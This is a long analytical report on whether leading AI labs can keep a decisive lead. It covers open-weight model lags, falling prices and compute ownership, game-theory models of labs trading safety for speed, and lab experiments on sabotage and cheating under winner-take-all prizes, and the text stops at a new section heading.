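An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so other people can run and modify it. Once an open-weight model matches a frontier model, any company with enough chips can offer the same capability.

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the leading model by about four months. For each day from January to May, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. Their test favors the follower, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If it must have a higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the six-month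 figure is probably closer to what a customer would notice.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result for hacking skills in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network on their own. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

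AISI found that the gap had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, while Epoch found that it had widened slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. They measured different skills, so both could be right. Neither found the steadily growing gap that a permanent lead would produce. However, GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

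Other comparisons show somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

If the rival in the earlier race for 100 units of profit needed seven months to catch up instead of four, being first would be worth 7 units. That would be a stronger reason to hurry, but the advantage would still be far less than 100 units.

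### Models that nobody outside can test

Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety or competitive reasons. Epoch's data include an early version of Mythos Preview and Google's unreleased AI co-mathematician, but neither has an index score. The large jump AISI found in Mythos Preview suggests that Anthropic may have been ahead in spring 2026, even though OpenAI led the public index.

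Delaying a model's release hides part of a developer's lead only if its rivals delay theirs for less time. Suppose a leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival releases a matching model four months after that. The true gap is seven months if the rival released its model as soon as it was ready, but four if it also waited three months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Both problems suggest that the real open-weight lag is longer than four months, but there is no good public estimate of how much longer.

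Labs also release some models only to certain customers. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply for it. A rival may match a lab's public models without matching the ones a bank or a drug company can buy.

### Old capabilities get cheap quickly

A company with a short lead could still do very well if it could charge a lot while the lead lasted. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and software engineering fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, the price of a capability roughly halves in the four months before an open-weight model matches it.

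An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For example, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in November 2021. By March 2023, OpenAI was charging $2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored much higher on a test of general knowledge. The fastest drops were the most recent, and Epoch wasn't sure they would continue.

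AI prices can fall without AI becoming a commodity, because a seller whose costs halve can halve its prices and keep the same percentage margin. Epoch's *Trends in AI* dashboard shows that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Cheaper chips therefore account for a factor of only about 1.5 in the annual fall in prices. The rest comes from more efficient models and from competition, but these data don't show how much each contributes.

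The price of the best model has fallen far less. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, after cutting its prices by 20%. The matching prices suggest that the two companies watch each other closely, though both could be charging well above cost. Meta offered Muse Ember, which it built for repetitive tasks, at $0.10 per million input tokens, one-eightieth of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged. Capability that was recently at the frontier becomes cheap, but customers still pay a lot for the newest models.

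### What a finished task costs

Price per token can mislead, because a model that costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens is more expensive to run. Sources disagree somewhat about whether AI is getting cheaper after accounting for token use. *The Price of Progress* argues that much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. OpenAI, however, says GPT-6.2 Astra outscores GPT-6 Astra on its test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

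OpenAI also says its model beats Fable 5.2 on that test at 5% of the cost. Since the two models have the same list prices, most of the difference would have to come from how many tokens each used and how many of those were billed at the discounted rate for reused input. The claim needs an independent check because OpenAI is describing its own product and chose which test to mention.

AISI's comparison is more useful because AISI doesn't sell models. It looked only at tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

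| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

The open-weight models were about 2.5 and 45 times cheaper, but this price comparison leaves out tasks that only the more expensive model can do. A low price doesn't help if the model never finds the bug, so a company with a small lead in capability can still charge far more for the hardest work.

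### Revenue can outlast a lead

Anthropic's revenue kept growing while its models gained and lost the lead, and it took in more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion. They thought this was new, since almost nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in 2025. If they are right, Anthropic's customers had only just gained a viable cheaper substitute, and it was too early to tell whether they would switch.

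OpenAI has a large business of a different kind, with around one billion users by September 2026. That is close to what Altman wanted when he told Stratechery he would rather have a website with a billion daily users than the best model, though not all of these users come every day. Two companies can evidently grow very large in the same market at the same time. This is consistent with several companies sharing an enormous prize, but it doesn't show how much each will keep.

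Switching costs still look low for businesses. Cloutier and colleagues describe AI companies giving away extra usage to compete for customers, which they would have less reason to do if those customers couldn't leave. A business can also use one company's large model to plan a job and another's small model to do the repetitive parts. People may find it harder to leave an assistant that has stored years of information about them, but few assistants have been around long enough to test this.

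### Most labs rent their chips

Computing power is more concentrated than AI capability, and control of it changes more slowly. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies can earn money from the race whichever lab is ahead.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 (an H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five labs. OpenAI's grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, and the last column shows how long the other labs would need to reach OpenAI's level if they grew as fast.

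| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Time behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Under 1 month |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 3 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 4 to 5 months |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 8 months |

These estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI. But they don't suggest any lab had a hardware lead the others couldn't close. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending, and Anthropic was also buying more.

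Hardware could still protect a lead for longer than good ideas can, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A lab that falls behind can't build enough computing power to catch up in four months, but at the moment it can usually rent it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, and Google is a direct competitor. As with SpaceXAI, Google's willingness to supply a rival is hard to reconcile with the belief that the first company to reach AGI wins. This dependence on renting also means that the cloud companies could make a lead permanent if they stopped renting to everyone else.

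### Was the 2023 forecast right?

In 2023, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. It is early to judge this forecast, since the period after those models has barely begun. But the forecast requires the same companies to stay in the lead and everyone else to fall further behind, and both conditions can be checked against the data so far.

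The first part has held up well. Since June 2024, every leader on Epoch's index has come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Newer companies are mostly competing elsewhere, such as the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, which released a low-cost model in November 2026. Epoch also estimates that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year, so a newcomer would need about 43 times as much money as three years earlier.

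The second part looks much weaker. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored about 17 points below OpenAI's o3, which came out the same month. Scout was a small model, so this gap exaggerates how far behind Meta was. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was only about 3 points behind the leader, or roughly three months of progress. Chinese labs have never been more than 14 months behind the frontier since 2023, even though Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power.

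Money doesn't guarantee a place in the group either. xAI has the largest known AI data centre, some of which it now rents out. Its Grok 4 matched o3's score in July 2025, but by April 2026 Grok 4.3 Beta was 9 points behind the leader, a gap of nearly eight months.

The data strongly support the claim that no single company has won so far, and give some support to the claim that hardly any new company can reach the very top.

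### How a real break would show

The decisive-prize belief is about what happens once AI can do most AI research, so today's short leads don't refute it. A short lead might even be enough to win. At 14 points a year, a company four months ahead leads by about 5 points. If its progress became ten times as fast and its rival's didn't, it would gain about 42 points on the rival in the next four months, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. But if the rival's progress also sped up tenfold four months later, the rival would still be only four months behind.

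The same measures could show whether this was happening:

| Measure | Recent value | What a break would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the top of Epoch's index | About seven weeks for a model, six months for a company | One company leads for more than a year, by a growing number of points |
| Growth of the top score | 14 points a year | The leader's score rises much faster while other companies' scores don't |
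| Open-weight lag | Four to seven months | The lag grows by a month every month, because nobody matches the leader's model |
| Price of a new capability | Falls 5- to 10-fold a year | The price stays high because only one company can offer it |

None of these measures clearly showed a break in trend by November 2026. METR found that Anthropic's internal scores had been rising about twice as fast since October 2025, but Epoch still describes the growth of the public frontier as a straight line. The speed-up may be too recent to show, or Anthropic may have kept some of the benefit in-house. The benchmarks may also be too easy to measure it. Epoch's margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro extends 3 points below its score and 9 points above, so the model could be considerably better than its score.

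A company about to pull away might also stop releasing its best models, and its public scores would then look normal or even make it seem to have fallen behind. Its use of computing power would be harder to hide. A lab following Bostrom's path would move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI has recently moved the other way. It used more of its computing power for research than for customers in 2024, but split it about evenly in 2025.

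## Game-theory models of how the prize changes racing

Leads in AI have been short so far, but labs act on the prize they expect. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how that expectation affects the race. In most of them, a bigger reward for finishing first makes developers faster or less careful. In some, developers also race for ordinary profits, as long as the danger is small.

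The modellers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer would want to change its own unless the others changed theirs too.

### Enmity

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give each team a capability level and let it choose a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If its safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. The payoffs are:

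- 1 for a team that builds the AI safely
- 1 − e for a team whose rival builds it safely
- 0 for everyone if there is a disaster

Enmity, e, measures how bad it is to lose. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the notation used earlier, W is 1 and L is 1 − e, so enmity is W − L. That makes it the part of the model closest to the decisive-prize belief.

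Suppose two teams both know that one is ahead by 0.2 in capability. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can win only by choosing a level more than 0.2 lower. Its payoff is then just under s − 0.2, compared with (1 − e) × s if it lets the leader win. Undercutting is worthwhile whenever e × s is greater than 0.2, so the leader can't choose a safety level above 0.2 ÷ e if it wants to stay in front.

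The earlier race for 100 units of profit can supply values for e, if a disaster leaves both firms with nothing:

| What the firms expect | Profits of first and second | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps everything | 100 and 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The rival catches up after four months and they share | 52 and 48 | 0.08 | 1 | 0% |
| The same, but competition cuts profits by nine-tenths | 8.8 and 4.8 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 56% |

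The first two rows are what one would expect, since a firm that can live with second place has little reason to gamble. The last row is more surprising. The value of being first is still 4 units, but the firms have much less to lose in a disaster. Commoditization therefore makes this race safer than a winner-take-all one, but more dangerous than a comfortable shared market. (The calculation counts only profits. Founders who would rather not die have a reason for caution at any profit margin.)

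Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability could be anything from 0 to 0.6. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average lead is 0.2 and the average chance of disaster is 80%. A team that knows the race is close knows that cutting precautions could help it win, while a team that doesn't know where it stands may be so far ahead or behind that cutting them would gain it nothing.

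### The price of one more month

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Slower capabilities research gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

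If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value, and all three labs, including the winner, share the other half equally. The winner ends up with four times as much as each of the others, which is a large advantage but well short of a decisive one. A lab that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

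Gan calculates a "hurdle", which is how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab, the hurdle works out as follows:

1. Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% of the lab's expected payoff, because money now is better than money later.
2. It is worth another 2.5% because it improves the lab's odds of winning the prize. The total is 2.75%.
3. The lab controls only a third of the danger, since the other two carry on whatever it does. A month of delay must therefore reduce the danger from its own research by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

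If all three labs delayed for a month and only just met this threshold, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. A racing lab turns down any delay that reduces the risk by less.

If a common rule sets one research share for every lab, the hurdle is only 0.25%, so labs would accept a month's delay for a thirty-third of the safety benefit that a racing lab demands. The hurdle is lower because slowing down together leaves each lab's odds of winning unchanged, and the safety benefit applies to all of the danger instead of a third of it.

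| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but a head start matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| They race, but a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| They choose separately, but a head start doesn't matter | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

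The size of the prize matters about as much as the value of a head start. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, racing labs spend 8% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe again falls to 49%.

One lab can't get most of this benefit by itself. If one lab slows to 0.06% while the others choose freely, the others slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. A lab that pauses alone, as OpenAI did in September 2026, is in roughly this position.

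### Assuming the speed of the race

Gan assumed the speed of the race from the start, so these results don't measure how much the prize speeds it up. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan then assumed that racing labs would use half of their computing power for capability research, and chose a value for the head start that would make them do so.

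Without the prize, the hurdle would be 0.75%, with 0.25 points from impatience and 0.5 points from each lab ignoring two-thirds of the danger. The calculation attributes the remaining 7.5 points to the prize because the other two factors don't explain them. Gan acknowledges that the assumed racing speed largely determines the prize's share. The calculation establishes only that if AI is this dangerous and labs still go this fast, impatience and shared danger can't be the whole explanation.

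The prize's share of the extra risk is also hard to determine, because the prize and labs' disregard for some of the danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take bigger risks for any reward, including the prize. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and a common rule. If labs first start to count all the danger from their own research, removing the prize afterwards closes only the remaining 39%. The average of the two figures is 65%.

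The prize also matters less if AI is safer than the AI Futures Project's example suggests. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the average share of the gap due to the prize falls to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, labs would spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even if a head start were worth nothing. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask about this takeoff, but a lab whose leaders made similar estimates could race at full speed without believing in a decisive prize.

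### Another lab in the race

More competitors make each lab less patient in this model, because each newcomer is another rival to take the prize from and leaves every lab responsible for a smaller share of the danger. With two labs, the hurdle is 5.0%, the labs spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. A third lab raises the hurdle to 8.3% and the chance of catastrophe to 75%. With four labs, the hurdle is 10.6%, and the labs spend all their computing power on capability research except a fixed 5% for safety.

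These figures weaken the case for starting another careful lab. The third lab is as careful as the first two, and Gan assumes that it adds no danger of its own, so the whole increase comes from how the labs react to one another. If each new lab brings its own danger, labs may respond by slowing down a little, but the total risk still rises at each step as the number of labs grows from one to five.

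*Racing to the precipice* reports a similar result. In its example where nobody knows anyone's capability, adding a third team lowers the safety level each team chooses from 0.3 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 80%.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, more goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. They find that mergers can sometimes improve welfare.

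They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI more dangerous in markets on one side of that size and less dangerous in markets on the other. A rule that limits computing power could therefore help in one market and do harm in another.

### Publishing everything at once

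In Gan's model, the race disappears if every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. The labs then share a single frontier, so no lab can get ahead, and extra research no longer improves a lab's odds of winning the prize.

Publication also makes labs take account of the whole danger. If one lab does enough extra research to bring the shared finish forward by a month, it benefits from arriving a month earlier, but it also makes every lab's AI more dangerous, including its own. It can no longer get all the benefit of its own speed while two-thirds of the danger comes from other labs' decisions. It therefore faces the same choice as the industry as a whole, and the hurdle falls from 8.3% to 0.25%.

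In Gan's model, publication slows the race only if it is complete and immediate. A lab that waits three months to publish has a three-month head start, which restores some of the incentive to race. A lab that keeps its best ideas to itself also has a reason to speed up again. Labs that publish old models but keep their newest methods secret therefore don't meet the model's condition. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same papers.

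Publishing findings is also different from revealing how capable an AI model is. In *Racing to the precipice*, learning how far behind it is gives a follower a reason to cut corners, but not the leader's technology. In the game-theory model with full publication, the follower gets the technology too, so it is no longer behind.

### When firms can respond to each other

In the models so far, each developer makes one fixed choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any time and react to what they observe. There is no finish line and no single prize. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink as its rival's capability grows at a rate β. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm's profits rise by about 22% when it alone advances by a tenth of a unit, fall by about 10% when only its rival does, and rise by about 11%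 when both do.

Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Racing means going at top speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety knowledge.

In the simplest version, the danger above the safety level is constant, and two boundaries determine what happens. The lower one is (1 − g) × (α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g) × α. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and α and β are still 2 and 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1:

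| Rate of disaster above the safety level | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They race. Permanent pacing breaks down, because either firm would earn more by racing whatever the other did. |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm paces if it expects the other to pace, and races if it expects the other to race. |
| Above 1 | Pacing is stable and permanent racing isn't. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader at the safety level gains by holding back for a while. |

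In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. If a leader slows while its rival keeps racing, it gets a short period of safety and loses its lead. This supports Altman's and Amodei's claims that they need others to slow down too, but only if AI is dangerous enough to be in the middle range and not so dangerous that a firm would benefit from slowing down even if its rival didn't.

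When firms have more to lose from a rival's progress, pacing becomes possible in more cases, while racing remains possible in the same cases as before. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, for example, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the upper one stays at 1. When each firm's progress mostly takes profits from the other, they gain little by advancing together, so they give up less by holding back together. If α rises from 2 to 2.5 instead, both boundaries rise, to 0.75 and 1.25, and pacing becomes harder.

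This is the earlier distinction between hope and fear, where α represents the hope of gaining from a lead and β represents the fear of a rival's lead. But if the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, a higher β also makes a racing firm give less weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race, which helps to sustain racing. In that case, the formulas give no simple rule for how the lower boundary compares.

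### Secrecy

Pacing in the middle range can rest on each firm's threat to race if the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore ask what happens if each firm can develop a model in secret for a fixed time before releasing it. A firm that cheats races unseen during that time and keeps its lead even after its rival finds out and starts to race. A longer delay gives the cheater a bigger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

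If the danger is low, pacing fails even with full openness, and if it is high, pacing works however long models stay hidden. In between, pacing works only if models stay hidden for no more than a certain time. In the example above, with a disaster rate of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3, that limit is about 0.27 units of time. If β is 1.5 instead of 1, the limit rises to about 0.37. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison between the two limits is meaningful. The limit rises because a firm that loses more from its rival's progress has more to fear from a race, so the firms can tolerate more secrecy.

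Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their progress before release, for example to an embedded outside evaluator such as METR. That is the first step in Amodei's plan for pacing.

This seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the precipice* that information is dangerous. In that paper's model, each team makes one final choice, so learning that a rival is close only encourages it to gamble. Firms that can keep adjusting can deter each other when each knows what the other is doing. Real labs can adjust while the race continues, but a lab that thinks it is one step from a permanent victory is close to making a final choice.

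That is also where belief in a decisive prize does the most damage to pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to race in response to a sprint works because the rival can still compete afterwards. If one hidden sprint could give a lab an insurmountable lead, that threat would not deter it.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has the most pessimistic result. Its two players, who are mainly countries, must decide whether to deploy AGI before it is safe. Suppose that deployment costs 10, that there is an 80% chance it goes well, and that a catastrophe would cost each player 200. The expected cost of catastrophe is then 40 for each of them. If the first to deploy takes the whole value of AGI, V, the expected payoffs are:

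- Leader: 0.8 × V − 40 − 10
- Follower: −40

The 40 appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player would rather lead whenever V is above 12.5, but deploying AGI has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 62.5. The range between these values is the "suicide region", in which each player deploys despite expecting a loss. If the loss from a catastrophe were 400 instead of 200, the upper limit would rise to 112.5 and the lower one would stay at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe doesn't deter either player and only widens the range in which they would do better to stop.

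The assumption that the follower gets nothing can be tested by giving it a share of V:

| Follower's share | A player would rather lead if V is above | Deployment is worthwhile if V is above | Suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 62.5 | 12.5 to 62.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 83 | 25 to 83 |
| 45% | 125 | 114 | None |
| 48% | 313 | 120 | None |

With these numbers, the suicide region disappears once the follower gets about 44%. Giving the follower a quarter makes the region slightly wider, because it reduces the leader's reward as well as the fear of coming second. The result depends heavily on the claim that the lead lasts. In the earlier example, where a rival catches up after four months, the second firm gets 48%, so there is no suicide region.

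It also depends on the player being sure that its rival is about to deploy. If neither deploys, neither suffers the catastrophe's loss of 40, so that loss no longer cancels out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites a contrary 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In their model, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are already competing, but they can see each other slow down, and greater danger makes them more willing to slow down themselves. So a large shared danger can restrain competitors only if they think that others might stop.

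A player that thinks it is safer than its rival is even quicker to deploy. Suppose it still gives its own AGI an 80% chance of going well but gives its rival's only 75%. Letting the rival go first now adds 10 to the expected loss from catastrophe, which exactly offsets the player's cost of deploying its own AGI. The player would therefore rather go first, however little AGI is worth. Altman's hope that someone other than Google would reach AGI first follows the same reasoning, as does Anthropic's case for working at the frontier. In this example, a perceived safety advantage of five percentage points is enough, and both rivals can believe they have it.

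### What the modellers had to assume

In all of these models, one developer's haste can cause a disaster for the others. Each developer gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the harm, so together they go faster than is best for the group unless something holds them back, such as full publication or a credible threat. This happens even without a decisive prize, though in the models that have a first place, a bigger gap between first and second makes it worse.

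None of the modellers shows that the first company to reach AGI would get the prize. Armstrong and his co-authors choose a value for enmity, Gan chooses how much of the industry's value goes to the winner, and the suicide region model assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. The models can therefore show what a firm would do if it held the belief, but they are not evidence that the belief is true or that anyone holds it.

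The modellers also assume that AI becomes safer with time. If safety research achieved nothing, delay in Gan's model would only add months of exposure to dangerous AI, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at a steady pace whatever the firms do, so firms never have to choose between spending on safety and spending on speed. The firms also lose only profits in a disaster. Pacing would be easier to sustain if executives cared about everyone else's losses too.

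These models mostly leave out customers. Gan's model counts no revenue from selling AI during the takeoff, so its labs never rush a release before the end of the quarter. Real labs do, which makes it hard to infer a lab's beliefs from its speed. A fast lab may expect a decisive prize, or it may think the risk is about 5%. At that level of risk, both Gan's labs and Fudenberg and Koh's firms could race at full speed for ordinary profits alone.

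## Experiments and simulation games on winner-take-all prizes

People generally try harder when winning pays much more than losing, as game-theory models assume. The evidence that they also break rules or take dangerous risks is more mixed. It comes from students competing for a few euros, racing drivers competing for thousands of dollars, and role-play exercises in which players run AI companies and governments.

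### Spending too much to win

In a common laboratory contest, players buy tickets in a lottery for a prize, and nobody gets their money back. If two players compete for a prize of 100 and care only about money, each should spend 25, because beyond that point spending another unit adds less than one unit to their expected winnings. If the prize doubles, each should spend 50.

Real players tend to spend more than this. They also overspend in auctions where everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder wins, at least when there are more than two bidders. One possible reason is that people enjoy winning for its own sake. If executives do too, labs might race harder than profit-based models predict.

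Overspending depends on the type of contest. In tournaments where players choose how hard to work and luck also affects the ranking, average effort is usually close to what theory predicts. An AI race resembles a lottery in that buying more chips improves a lab's chances without guaranteeing success. Unlike a lottery player who loses the stake, though, a losing lab still has its data centres and can use them to serve customers.

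### Sabotage

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, studied what happens when competitors can also harm each other. They recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt, who earned an average of €19.40 for about two hours. The students played in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. In each round:

1. One student, acting as the employer, chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's prize and the prize for each of the two losers.
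2. The other three each chose a level of effort, which raised their own output, and a level of sabotage, which lowered the output of both rivals. Both cost them money.
3. The computer added some luck, and the student with the highest output won.

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize gap, though by less than theory predicts. The table compares the largest gap with equal pay for everyone:

| | Predicted increase | Observed increase |
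|---|---|---|
| Effort | 56 | 20.9 |
| Sabotage | 16 | 8.2 |
| Output | 24 | 4.7 |

Two saboteurs reduced each student's output, so when the prize gap grew, the extra sabotage cancelled about 16 of the 21 units of extra effort. The remaining gain in output was too small to distinguish from chance.

The students also worked and sabotaged each other when everyone got equal pay and neither activity could earn them more. In the basic version of the experiment, effort under equal pay averaged 24.9 and sabotage averaged 5.7, although theory predicts zero for both. Some of the students may simply have been bored or spiteful.

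The sabotage result is reasonably good evidence that a bigger prize gap makes people more willing to harm rivals, and Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) reported the same pattern in the published version. But a participant acting as the employer chose the gap each time, and employers may have chosen large gaps in groups that were already behaving differently. A stricter experiment would have avoided this problem by assigning the gap at random.

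The experiment is weaker evidence about safety. Sabotage is deliberate harm to a rival, like Musk's attempt to draw staff away from OpenAI, while a lab that skips a safety test doesn't intend to harm anyone. Students who sabotaged others also never risked destroying the prize.

### Talking to competitors

Harbring and Irlenbusch tried two ways of reducing sabotage. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the players as an employer and employees and used the word "sabotage", where the basic version had asked them to choose "number A" and "number B". Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. (Apparently some people will do a thing called B that they wouldn't do under its real name.)

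Letting all four players message each other worked better. Sabotage fell to 4.4, effort rose from 34.3 to 43.6, and output more than doubled. In nearly half the rounds, the employer chose high, equal pay for everyone, which removed the prize for coming first.

This supports Amodei's and Altman's hope that labs could agree to slow down, with two caveats. The students were talking with someone who could abolish the prize, which AI companies can't do unless a government or their investors take that role. The benefits of talking for effort and sabotage also disappeared in the final round, when nobody expected to deal with the group again. A lab that expects to win permanently soon may think it is in the same position.

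### Cheating

In *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?* (2007), Schwieren and Weichselbaumer tested whether a winner-take-all prize makes people break rules. They had 65 students in Barcelona solve computer mazes for half an hour and report their own totals. Some earned 30 cents per maze. The others competed in groups of six. The student who reported the most mazes in each group earned €1.80 per maze, and the other five got only their €3 attendance fee. Students could cheat by exaggerating their totals, switching to easier mazes or using the game's built-in help, and hidden software recorded what they did.

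A slightly larger share of students cheated when competing for the winner-take-all prize (42.4%) than when paid for each maze they solved (37.5%). Students competing for the prize didn't solve more mazes. The difference in cheating could easily be due to chance, but the experiment had too few students to rule out a large effect. A rough calculation from these figures gives a plausible range from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 29.

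Cheating may have become more severe. Students exaggerated their totals by an average of 2.9 mazes when competing, compared with 1.3 otherwise, though this result was only marginally significant. The increase was concentrated among students who were bad at mazes. Those who solved more than the median number didn't cheat noticeably more when competing. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer suggest that the weaker players may have been trying to save face or keep some chance of winning.

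If the same is true of AI companies, a decisive prize would give the labs that are behind a stronger temptation to cut precautions than the leader. In *Racing to the precipice*, a follower that does this puts pressure on the leader to do the same. But unlike the students, who couldn't be hurt by their cheating, a lab that cuts precautions can suffer from its own accident.

Some other experiments have found clearly more dishonesty under a winner-take-all prize than under pay for each unit of work. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, however, the main difference was between targets and other kinds of pay. People made words from anagrams over seven rounds and could claim words they hadn't found. Those who had to reach a target cheated significantly more than those who competed in a tournament or earned money for each word. All three groups were about equally productive.

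People may be more tempted to lie to meet a target than to win a contest, because they know exactly how large a lie the target requires but have to guess what their rivals will report. A lab that will lose its funding unless it reaches a milestone could therefore have a stronger reason to cut corners than one that only wants to beat its competitors, whatever it believes about the prize for AGI.

### Faster cars, and perhaps more crashes

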